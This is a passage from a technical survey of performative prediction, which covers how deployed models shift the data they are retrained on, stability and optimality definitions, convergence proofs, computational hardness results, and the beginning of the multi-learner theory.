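# Performative prediction and multi-agent deployment: when AI systems change the data they learn from

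## How a deployed model changes the data it is judged on

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. Standard machine learning theory assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the past cases used to fit the model. This assumption fails when people act on the model's output. Traffic forecasts redirect traffic, recommendations shape what people watch, and a price forecast moves the price when enough money is traded on it. The developers may then find that the model no longer fits, retrain it on newer data, and deploy a replacement that changes the data again. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this loop first for one model and one population, and later for several models acting on the same population. How well the results describe many AI agents in a shared environment is a harder question, and the answer depends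 on definitions that are easiest to understand with a single model.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual example of a bank that scores loan applicants. The bank charges a high interest rate to anyone with a high estimated risk of default, and the heavier payments make default more likely. Suppose one group of applicants would default 10 percent of the time at the bank's ordinary interest rate. The model puts their risk at 15 percent, the bank raises their interest rate, and 15 percent of them then default. The score looks accurate, and retraining on the new records will reproduce it, even though the bank caused a third of the defaults by raising the interest rate in response to the score.

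Applicants can also react to the model directly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that people who learn what the bank rewards may change their payment patterns to look safer, and the correlations in the old records then stop holding. This strategic behaviour is harder to fix than the interest-rate effect, which the paper suggests the bank could perhaps deal with by predicting default separately for each rate it might charge.

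Acting on a forecast can make it wrong as well as confirm it. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models. When one predicts a high chance of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. When the other predicts a high chance of readmission, the hospital may provide follow-up care that prevents the readmission and makes the forecast wrong.

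### Drift from outside and drift the model causes

Some changes in a bank's records have nothing to do with its model. A recession raises defaults whatever the scores were, just as an ageing population changes a hospital's patients. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this intrinsic drift, and uses "performative drift" for changes that a model causes. The difference matters because when a bank retrains in response to its own model's effects, the new model changes the data again, whereas retraining during a recession has no effect on the recession.

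Most real settings contain both. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data in round t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its predictions. D(θ) is the population's response to that model, Pₜ is what outside forces produce in round t, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data that comes from those forces. The model has no effect on the data when αₜ = 1 and is the only source of change when αₜ = 0, the case Perdomo and colleagues studied. They chose this case because research on drift from arbitrary causes had struggled to agree on a common language or objective. Their environment also has no memory, so deploying the same model this year and next year yields the same data.

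Records alone rarely show whether a model's predictions or an outside trend caused the data to drift, and ordinary drift detectors only detect that the data have changed. To test for the effect of predictions, Gower-Winter and colleagues vary them on purpose. Their method divides the range of a feature into bands, gives every case in a band the same label regardless of what a real model would predict, and swaps the labels after a set number of cases. If predictions attract similar cases, a band should fill up faster under one label than under the other. Changes caused by an outside trend would rarely coincide with the swaps. In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the false alarm rate stayed between 0 and 20 percent, but the test missed weak feedback when the swaps came too quickly, and it detected less as a larger share of cases went to an ordinary model. The researchers had added the feedback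 to the data themselves, which makes this an easier test than a live system. Another drawback is that a bank using the method would have to give some applicants arbitrary scores.

### Where the idea came from

The term "performative" goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied utterances that perform an act, such as "I apologize". The sociologist Michel Callon extended the idea to markets, arguing that economics helps to shape the economy it describes, as Fridson (2017) recounts in a review of *Do Economists Make Markets?*. The best-known case is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, published in 1973. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the theory succeeded because traders used it and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. *Counterperformativity*,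 by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes cases in which using a model instead undermines its assumptions. MacKenzie's scale of performativity runs from a model that is merely in use, through one that changes behaviour, to one that makes the world resemble the model. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) apply this scale to machine learning in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*. The mathematics below requires only the middle level, a model that changes behaviour.

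Economists had meanwhile asked whether a public forecast can come true. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it could not, at least with the tools of economic theory and statistics, because an authoritative forecast alters the activity it concerns. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued in 1954 that it could. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, illustrate their argument with a graph that plots each possible forecast against the outcome it would cause, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, at some point. The forecast at that point comes true after it is published.

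Machine learning researchers came to this problem by studying cheating. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), starts with the finding that the number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other then alters its own features, at a cost, to be accepted. The 2020 framework of Perdomo and colleagues drops the cost function and the motive and keeps only the link from the published model to the resulting data, so it includes gaming as a special case, along with cases involving interest rates and traffic.

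### Definitions

That link is the distribution map, D(θ): the rule that gives the distribution of features and outcomes once the model with parameters θ is in use. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a single case z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

The parameters enter twice, once through the predictions and once through the data. To pull the two apart, Perdomo and colleagues define a decoupled risk, the loss of one model φ on data that another model θ produced:

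DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z from D(θ)

A bank that tests a new model on records collected while the old model was in use is measuring decoupled risk. It can measure the new model's performative risk only by deploying that model.

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model fits its data better, so that DPR(θₛ, φ) is lowest at φ = θₛ. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all. Repeated risk minimization is an idealized form of retraining in which each round deploys the best fit to the data from the round before:

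θₜ₊₁ = the φ that minimizes DPR(θₜ, φ)

A model is stable when this procedure no longer changes it. Anyone can check stability with the data at hand by refitting and seeing whether the same model comes back. Optimality is much harder to verify because it depends on the data that every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers for this reason. In the bank example, a score of 15 percent stays the same after every refit, and so would a score of 10 percent if the bank had started with it. The bank can't tell from the records collected under one score that the other is also stable.

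A stable model need not exist. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues rule out such jumps with a condition on the distribution map that they call sensitivity:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε |θ − θ′|

The distance W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, W is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. Formally, W(P, Q) = min E|z − z′|, where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws z from P with draws z′ from Q. The constant ε therefore limits how far the data can move per unit change in the model, and ε = 0 is the ordinary case of fixed data.

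Two properties of the loss complete the list. Strong convexity means that the loss, as a function of the model, curves upward everywhere at least as much as a bowl of curvature γ:

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)|θ′ − θ|²

The symbol ∇ℓ denotes the gradient, the slope of the loss as the parameters change. Smoothness limits how quickly that slope responds to a change in the data:

|∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)| ≤ β |z − z′|

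Perdomo and colleagues require the same limit β for changes in the model. The three constants combine into the feedback ratio, ρ = εβ/γ. If the deployed model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the slope of the loss by at most εβ, and the model that best fits the new data by at most εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, each correction is smaller than the one before, and retraining provably converges.

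### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, for some θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and εθX is the effect of the forecast. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, while the model predicts 0.5 + θ.

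Before anyone deploys an informative forecast, θ is 0 and the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Ordinary learning finds the best fit to those data, θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the chance of heads to 74 percent, so the next round gives θ = 0.24, and the following round gives 0.248. Each round applies the rule θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, which converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. For this loss β and γ both equal 2, so the feedback ratio is 0.2, matching the rate at which the gap to the stable model shrinks. Each round leaves a fifth of the previous gap, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

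The optimal model lies elsewhere. Working out the expected squared error gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. Squared error has two components, and splitting them shows where the gain comes from. One component is the randomness of the coin, p(1 − p) for a chance of heads p, which no forecast can remove. The other is the squared gap between the forecast and p.

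| Model | θ | Forecast of heads (X = +1) | True chance of heads | Loss from randomness | Loss from the gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated: it forecasts 75 percent and the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal model is overconfident by almost seven percentage points and still has the lower loss, because its bolder forecasts make the coin more lopsided and hence easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes to low risk learning and steering. They split the performative risk of a new model θ, relative to the model φ now in use, as follows:

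PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, and the bracket is the change in loss caused by the model's effect on the data. Moving from the stable coin model to the optimal one raises the first term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but the effect on the data lowers the loss by 0.0111. A developer who compared the two models on existing records would therefore reject the better one. Retraining would also move away from the better model, from 0.333 to 0.267 and then 0.253, approaching 0.25.

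In this literature, "optimal" means optimal for whoever chose the loss, so whether steering is welcome depends on what the loss measures. Squared error is lower when outcomes are easy to forecast, and borrowers who are nearly certain to default are as easy to forecast as borrowers who are nearly certain to repay.

### Several learners and one notation

When several learners act on one population, each learner's data depend on everyone's models. A Nash equilibrium is a set of models from which no learner gains by changing its own model alone. Write PRᵢ for learner i's performative risk and θ₋ᵢ for the models of all the others. The condition is

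PRᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≤ PRᵢ(θ′, θ₋ᵢ) for every learner i and every alternative θ′

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) considers both the Nash equilibrium and a weaker notion, the stable equilibrium, in which each model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. In one example, several navigation apps forecast travel times in a city, and drivers respond to all of them. At a stable equilibrium, no app can improve its fit to the travel times it observes, whereas at a Nash equilibrium, no app can do better even after allowing for the drivers it would redirect. With a single learner, the stable equilibrium reduces to performative stability and the Nash equilibrium to performative optimality.

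Some learners never settle on one model, and for these the usual yardstick is regret, the learner's total loss over T rounds minus that of the best single fixed model on the same data:

Reg(T) = Σ PR(θₜ) − min over φ of Σ DPR(θₜ, φ)

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, Reg(T)/T, ends up at zero or below. Regret compares models on the same data, so a learner that keeps the stable coin model forever has no regret, since no other model fits its data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also discuss a stricter measure, performative regret, which compares the learner with the optimal model on the data that the optimal model would have produced. By that measure, the same learner does worse than the optimal model by about 0.004 in every round.

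Two more quantities describe groups of learners. The step size, η, is how far a learner moves its model in one update, if it adjusts gradually instead of refitting from scratch. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) defines collective influence, L, as the sum of the weights with which learners affect a shared outcome. A learner's weight is like a hedge fund's capital, which determines how far the fund can move a price.

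The papers use the same letters for different things. Lee and Zrnic also reverse the order of the two models in the decoupled risk. The meanings in the middle column below apply from here on, regardless of the original paper's notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usage in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Sensitivity of the data to the model | Narang and colleagues write γ |
| β | Smoothness of the loss | Lee and Zrnic use separate constants for data and model |
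| γ | Strong convexity of the loss | Narang and colleagues write α; Lee and Zrnic write μ |
| ρ | Feedback ratio, εβ/γ | Narang and colleagues use ρ for a ratio that combines all learners; Lee and Zrnic write γ for a version scaled down by the outside share of the data |
| n | Number of learners | Perdomo and colleagues use n for sample size |
| η | Step size | Piliouras and Yu call it the learning rate |
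| L | Collective influence | Lee and Zrnic use L for the steepness of performative risk |

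## Proofs about a single learner

In the coin example, retraining settles because each change in the forecast moves the coin by only a fifth as much. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in the same way in a much wider class of problems. Their theorem has these assumptions:

- The permitted models form a closed convex set, so any weighted average of two permitted models is also permitted.
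- The distribution map has sensitivity ε.
- The loss is smooth with constant β, both in the data and in the model.
- The loss is strongly convex in the model, with constant γ.

Write G(θ) for the best fit to the data that θ produces, which is the model that repeated risk minimization deploys after θ. For any two models θ and θ′, the theorem then gives

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ ρ |θ − θ′|, with ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θₛ, and retraining from any starting point θ₀ comes within distance δ of θₛ after at most log(|θ₀ − θₛ|/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds.

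### Why each round shrinks the distance

Let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the best fits for two models θ and θ′. By the definition of sensitivity, the data the two models produce differ by at most ε|θ − θ′| in earth mover's distance.

The average slope of the loss at b is zero on the data from θ′, because b is the best fit to those data. (If b lies on the edge of the permitted set, the slope may instead point uphill towards the other permitted models, and the argument still works.) The earth mover's distance pairs every case from θ′ with a case from θ, and smoothness limits the difference in slope within a pair to β times the distance between the two cases. The average slope at b on the data from θ is therefore at most εβ|θ − θ′|.

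A strongly convex loss has a small slope only near its minimum, so b can't be far from a. To make this exact, apply the definition of strong convexity twice to the loss on the data from θ, once starting from b and once from a:

DPR(θ, a) ≥ DPR(θ, b) + ∇DPR(θ, b)·(a − b) + (γ/2)|a − b|²

DPR(θ, b) ≥ DPR(θ, a) + (γ/2)|a − b|²

The second line has no slope term because a is the best fit to these data. Adding the two lines and using the limit on the slope gives

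γ|a − b|² ≤ ∇DPR(θ, b)·(b − a) ≤ εβ |θ − θ′| |a − b|

Dividing by γ|a − b| leaves |a − b| ≤ ρ|θ − θ′|, as claimed.

The rest follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem. If ρ is below 1, each change to the model is at most ρ times the size of the previous one. The sizes of the changes add up to at most |θ₁ − θ₀|/(1 − ρ), so the models converge, and retraining leaves their limit unchanged. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

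The speed of convergence depends heavily on ρ. At ρ = 0.5, seven rounds reduce the model's distance from the stable model to less than 1 percent of its starting value. At ρ = 0.99, this can take about 460 rounds.

A real bank also has a limited number of records, and it may adjust its model in small steps instead of refitting it each time. Perdomo and colleagues cover both cases with weaker guarantees. For very small gradient steps, their proof requires ρ to be below β/(β + γ), which lies between one half and 1. They left open whether gradual updates are really less stable or the proof's limit is stricter than necessary. For refitting on samples, they require ρ to be below one half and the number of records per round to grow like (1/εδ)ᵐ, where m is the total number of features and outcomes. With ten features and one outcome, halving the tolerance δ multiplies that number of records by 2,048.

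The people in the sample may also react to predictions differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that tests route forecasts on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers make the forecasts come true and the wider population makes them fail, so the test results look far too good. The paper proves upper bounds on this error, which loosen as the predictions change more people's behaviour.

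### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the conditions is there only for convenience. They give an example for each one in which retraining fails once the condition is gone:

| Condition dropped | Loss | Outcome y after deploying θ | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | (y − θ)² | 1 + εθ, with ε at least 1 | Models grow without limit |
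| Strong convexity | βyθ, with θ from −1 to 1 | εθ | Alternates between −1 and 1 |
| Smoothness | C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², with C large | εθ | Alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
| Finite sensitivity | (y − θ)², with θ from 0 to 1 | 0 if θ is at least ½, otherwise 1 | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

In the first example, the best fit equals the outcome, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 1, θ rises by 1 every round and no stable model exists. With ε = 2, the stable model is θ = −1, but retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, doubling the distance from the stable model each round.

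The example without strong convexity is more surprising, because retraining fails there however small ε is. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is always at an end of the range, −1 if the outcome is even slightly positive and 1 if it is slightly negative. A tiny change in the data can therefore move the best fit from one end to the other. Strong convexity, which in ordinary learning mostly affects how fast an algorithm reaches the best model, here determines whether retraining converges at all. The loss in the third example has enough curvature, but its slope jumps at a kink, and the jump has the same effect.

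The last row is the threshold example from the previous section, in which no model is the best fit to the data it produces. The models 0.499 and 0.501 are 0.002 apart, but the data they produce are 1 apart, so ε must be at least 500. Pairs of models closer to the threshold, one on each side, require larger values, so no finite ε is enough.

Retraining also has the maximum loss of 1 every time here, because it deploys a forecast of 1 when the outcome will be 0 and a forecast of 0 when the outcome will be 1. A bank that ignored its records and always forecast ½ would have a loss of ¼, the lowest possible performative risk.

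If the outcome fell from 1 to 0 along a steep but continuous line instead of jumping, the line would pass through the point where forecast and outcome are both ½, and the model that forecasts ½ would be stable. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the permitted models form a closed, bounded, convex set and the loss is convex and continuous. But retraining may not reach it. On the steep line, a forecast slightly above ½ produces an outcome well below ½, and each refit overshoots by more than the last.

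### How far a stable model can be from the optimal one

Convergence is only useful to the bank if the stable model is a good one. Perdomo and colleagues limit its distance from the optimal model by adding the assumption that the loss on a case changes by at most K when the case moves by one unit:

|θₒ − θₛ| ≤ 2Kε/γ

The proof bounds the distance d between the stable and optimal models. On the data that the stable model produces, the stable model is the best fit, so strong convexity makes the optimal model's risk higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model instead shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower that model's risk by at most Kεd. After this shift, the optimal model's risk is no higher than the stable model's risk on its own data, so Kεd must be at least γd²/2, and d can be at most 2Kε/γ.

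For the coin with μ and ε both at 0.2, K is 1 as long as forecasts stay between 0 and 100 percent. The bound is therefore 0.2, while the true distance is 0.083. When feedback is weak, a bank that only retrains will end up close to the optimal model.

With strong feedback this can fail completely, even while ρ is below 1. Take a coin with no bias of its own, so μ = 0, and raise ε to 0.8. The feedback ratio is now 0.8 and retraining converges to the only stable model, θ = 0, which forecasts heads half the time whatever X is. The coin duly lands heads half the time. But the performative risk is now

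PR(θ) = ¼ − 0.6θ²

and this is highest at θ = 0. Suppose the forecaster starts from θ = ½ and so predicts heads with certainty when X = +1. The coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the risk is 0.10. Refitting gives θ = 0.4, which has a loss of 0.09 on the existing records, but after deployment the risk is 0.154. The next refit raises it to 0.189, and it continues towards 0.25. Every round improves the fit to the records at hand and makes the deployed model worse. The bound on the distance still holds, but it is 0.8, wider than the whole range of permitted models.

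This happens because the performative risk can curve downwards even when the loss on any fixed data set curves upwards. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that iterative methods are guaranteed to find the optimal model only if the performative risk itself is convex, which is a much stronger condition than convexity of the loss.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a more general version for predictions that change outcomes but not features. The paper uses a strict standard of accuracy called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection as well as overall. A predictor that meets this standard is also stable, and a learner allowed to randomize can find one efficiently even if outcomes respond discontinuously to predictions. For some distribution maps, however, a multicalibrated predictor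 has the highest performative risk in the comparison class. The fair coin's forecast of 50 percent for everyone is an example, because it gives the correct odds but explains none of the variation in outcomes. This weakens the historical argument about whether a public forecast can come true, since a forecast can come true and still be the least accurate one available.

### Predictions instead of parameters

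The 2020 theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. It also measures change in the model by its parameters, but borrowers react to predictions, and two networks with quite different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore lets the data depend on the prediction function f. Its proof requires the loss to be strongly convex only in the prediction, and squared error satisfies this for any network.

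In exchange they use a stricter measure of how far the data move. The χ² divergence takes the squared difference between two probability densities, divides it by one of the densities, and adds up the result over all possible cases. Their sensitivity, written s here to keep it apart from ε, satisfies

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ s · E|f(x) − f′(x)|²

where the average is over the population before any deployment. Let M be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and let C limit how much rarer any kind of case can become after a deployment. The proof follows the same path as the one above, and each round multiplies the distance between prediction functions by at most M√(Cs)/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable predictor, provided that any average of two permitted prediction functions is also permitted. Networks of a fixed size usually fail that last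 condition. For them the paper proves, with squared error, that retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictor if twice the factor is below 1. The neighbourhood shrinks as the networks get better at approximating the ideal predictor.

A small sensitivity measured with the earth mover's distance would not have guaranteed that retraining converges. Mofakhami and colleagues construct a problem in which each model is a line through the origin whose steepness depends on a number k between 1 and 3, and deploying it gathers all the cases at a single point. The best response to k is 15/(4k), so retraining can alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, however small the earth mover's sensitivity is. A sensitivity condition based on the χ² divergence excludes this example, because the divergence is infinite between data sets gathered at two different points. For the same reason, the condition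 excludes any population in which one model produces kinds of cases that never occur under another.

The paper's own example shows how demanding the conditions are. A lender rejects each applicant with a probability equal to their predicted risk plus a constant δ, and rejected applicants draw new features at random and apply again. The factor is (1 − δ)/δ, so the basic guarantee requires δ above ½, and the version for neural networks requires δ above ⅔. Since δ is the lowest chance of rejection that anyone faces, the lender would have to reject even its safest applicants more than half the time. The theorem doesn't cover less extreme settings, though retraining may well settle in them.

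### Training on older data

Retraining as described so far uses only the latest round's records. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, first show that this kind of retraining cannot be guaranteed to converge any faster. For the 2020 assumptions, they construct a problem in which the distance to the stable model shrinks no faster than the theorem guarantees. They do the same for a refined version of the prediction-based theorem, which removes C and leaves a factor of M√s/γ.

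If the learner trains on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds, the factor falls to (√3/2)·M√s/γ. Retraining then converges as long as M√s/γ is below about 1.155, compared with a limit of 1 when the learner trains only on the latest data. The comparison is exact only when C is close to 1, which means that no deployment makes any kind of case much rarer.

A simple case shows why old data help. If the outcome is −1.1θ, retraining on the latest round starting from θ = 1 gives −1.1, 1.21 and −1.33, and the swings keep growing. Training on the average of the last two rounds gives −1.1, 0.055, 0.575 and −0.346, and the swings die out because the errors from the two rounds often have opposite signs and partly cancel. Averaging can't help when the errors all have the same sign. If the outcome is 1 + θ, as in the first row of the table above, no stable model exists, so no mixture of old data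 can produce one. The extension to 1.155 is therefore specific to the prediction-based setting, and nothing similar can hold for every problem under the 2020 assumptions.

Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that, under the 2020 assumptions, for some problems the distance shrinks by a factor of at best ρ/2 per round, however the learner weights its past data.

### When finding a stable model is intractable

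These results leave open whether another method could find stable models when ρ is well above 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard PPAD problem is to find a dead end in a huge network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. The search starts from a junction with a street out but none in, and a dead end must exist because following the streets from there eventually leads to one. A computer can quickly look up the streets at any one junction, but the number of junctions grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description,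 so following the whole route may take far too long. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is another PPAD-complete problem, and decades of work on it have produced no fast method.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about retraining. The hard problem gives a matrix A and a vector b, and asks for a point θ, with all coordinates between 0 and 1, such that

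(φ − θ)·(Aθ + b) ≥ −τ′ for every other such point φ

This problem can be read as finding an equilibrium of a game. Each coordinate of θ is a player's probability of choosing one of two actions, and the matching coordinate of Aθ + b is how much the player loses by choosing that action more often. Earlier work had shown that the problem is PPAD-complete even for a fixed tolerance τ′ of about 0.0147 and a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to at most 1 in absolute value.

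Now invent a population whose data, after the deployment of θ, consist of the single point

z = θ − κ(Aθ + b)

with κ a small positive number, and use the squared loss ½|θ − z|². The slope of this loss at the deployed model is θ − z, which equals κ(Aθ + b). A model is approximately stable, with tolerance τ, if (φ − θ)·(θ − z) ≥ −τ for every permitted φ. Set κ = τ/τ′ and divide both sides by κ, and this becomes exactly the hard problem. Any method that finds approximately stable models would therefore solve the hard problem too.

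The feedback ratio ρ of this population is at most 1 + κ, because the loss has β = γ = 1 and moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most one unit through the first term and κ through the second. For a tolerance of 0.001, ρ is at most about 1.07. At such values the data nearly match the model that produced them, so almost every model looks almost stable, and the small remaining differences encode the game.

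Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that does not depend on assumptions about PPAD. If a learner can only deploy models and observe the refit that each one leads to, some problems with ρ slightly above 1 require a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The change at ρ = 1 is abrupt. At exactly 1, retraining can cycle forever, for example between θ and −θ when the outcome is −θ. But the ellipsoid method, which repeatedly cuts away regions that can't contain a solution, still finds an approximately stable model in time polynomial in the number of parameters and the digits of precision. It also works when ρ is above 1 by a small margin, which shrinks with the fourth power of the tolerance. A developer could try to bring ρ back below 1 by adding a penalty to the loss that increases γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove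 the meaningful equilibria. The penalty changes the problem, so a model that is stable with it may not be stable without it.

Optimal models are no easier to find. Hardt and colleagues had shown in their paper on strategic classification that finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that there is probably no fast way to find even a classifier that can't be improved by changing a single label.

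These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every problem of the given kind, but they don't show how often hard problems arise in practice. The population in the proof follows a rule designed to encode a game, and real borrowers or drivers may behave more simply. For ordinary strategic classification, where people change their features at a fixed cost, it is still unknown how hard it is to find a stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that this case may be easier, but they prove that the problem is hard when the institution's choice of classifier also sets the costs, for example through audits and penalties.

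The difficulty of finding a stable model also depends on the number of parameters. If there is only one, and the refit changes continuously with the deployed model, a bank can check whether the refit lies above or below the deployed model and halve the search range each time. Twenty deployments then locate a stable model to within a millionth of the original range. The PPAD result and the lower bound on deployments apply to a single fixed model, and a learner can sometimes avoid them by randomizing over several models.

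A given problem can be easy even when the ratio ρ is above 1, because the constants ε and β are the largest values that occur anywhere and γ is the smallest. For example, if deployment strongly changes a feature that has no bearing on the best fit, ε and ρ are large, but retraining may still settle within a few rounds.

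## Proofs about many learners: when joint retraining settles

A learner that would settle on its own may never settle when others retrain on the same population, because each refit changes the data for everyone. Narang and colleagues extend the single-learner theory to this case. Learner i chooses a model θᵢ, and its data come from a distribution map Dᵢ that depends on the models of all n learners. Its performative risk is

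PRᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = E[ℓᵢ(z; θᵢ)], with z from Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ)

Learners may all share one data distribution, as navigation apps do when they observe the same travel times, or each may have its own, as universities do when applicants write a different application for each. Narang and colleagues assume that the learners know each other's models, since a population can only react to models that are in effect public. Retraining does not use this knowledge, because the other models affect a learner only through its data.

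### The part of the slope that retraining ignores

Unlike a stable equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium takes each learner's own effect on the data into account. The difference appears in the slope of PRᵢ as learner i changes its model, which has two parts, Pᵢ + Qᵢ:

Pᵢ = E[∇ℓᵢ(z; θᵢ)], with z from Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ)

Qᵢ = the slope in u, at u = θᵢ, of E[ℓᵢ(z; θᵢ)], with z from Dᵢ(u, θ₋ᵢ)

Pᵢ is the change in loss when the predictions change and the data stay the same. Qᵢ is the change in loss when the data respond to the new model and the predictions stay the same. A learner that refits on its records responds only to Pᵢ and stops changing when Pᵢ is zero. At a Nash equilibrium, Pᵢ + Qᵢ is zero instead.

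Suppose two forecasters share the coin from the first section. Forecaster i predicts heads with probability ½ + θᵢX, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + 0.2X + 0.1(θ₁ + θ₂)X. Each has half the single forecaster's influence, so retraining still takes both to 0.25. At that point Pᵢ is zero but Qᵢ is −0.05, so either forecaster could lower its loss by raising θᵢ. The Nash equilibrium is at 0.286. Their combined loss is lowest at 0.333, which is also the optimal model for a single forecaster.

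| Both forecasters at | θ | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.286 | 0.1847 |
| Lowest combined loss | 0.333 | 0.1833 |

The Nash equilibrium doesn't minimize the combined loss because a bolder forecast also makes the coin easier for the other forecaster to predict, and neither forecaster's own loss includes that benefit. With ten forecasters who each have a tenth of the influence, the Nash equilibrium is at 0.256, almost the same as the stable equilibrium. Ignoring Qᵢ raises a learner's loss less when the learner has less influence of its own.

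### The condition for convergence

In joint retraining, all learners refit on their latest data and deploy their new models at the same time. Suppose that learner i's loss depends only on its own model and data, with smoothness βᵢ and strong convexity γᵢ. Write θ for all n models joined into one long vector. The sensitivity εᵢ now limits how far learner i's data move when any of the models change:

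W(Dᵢ(θ), Dᵢ(θ′)) ≤ εᵢ |θ − θ′|

Narang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and that joint retraining converges to it from any starting point, if

R = √( Σ (βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ)² ) < 1, with the sum over all learners

The proof compares two sets of deployed models, θ and θ′. Learner i's data differ by at most εᵢ|θ − θ′| between them, so, as in the single-learner proof, its best fits differ by at most (βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ)|θ − θ′|. The squared length of the long vector is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, so squaring the n bounds, adding them and taking the square root shows that the two sets of refitted models differ by at most R|θ − θ′|. If R is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most R.

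R can greatly overstate the risk that retraining won't settle, because it measures how strongly each learner's data react but not whose models they react to. Suppose learner 1's outcome is always 1 and learner 2's outcome is 1 + 5θ₁. With squared loss, R is 5, yet retraining settles after two rounds at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 6, because learner 2's model doesn't affect learner 1's data.

### When influence adds up

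In other cases the condition is exact. Let n learners forecast the same quantity, each with a single number θᵢ and squared loss, and let the average outcome be

z = a + s(θ₁ + … + θₙ)

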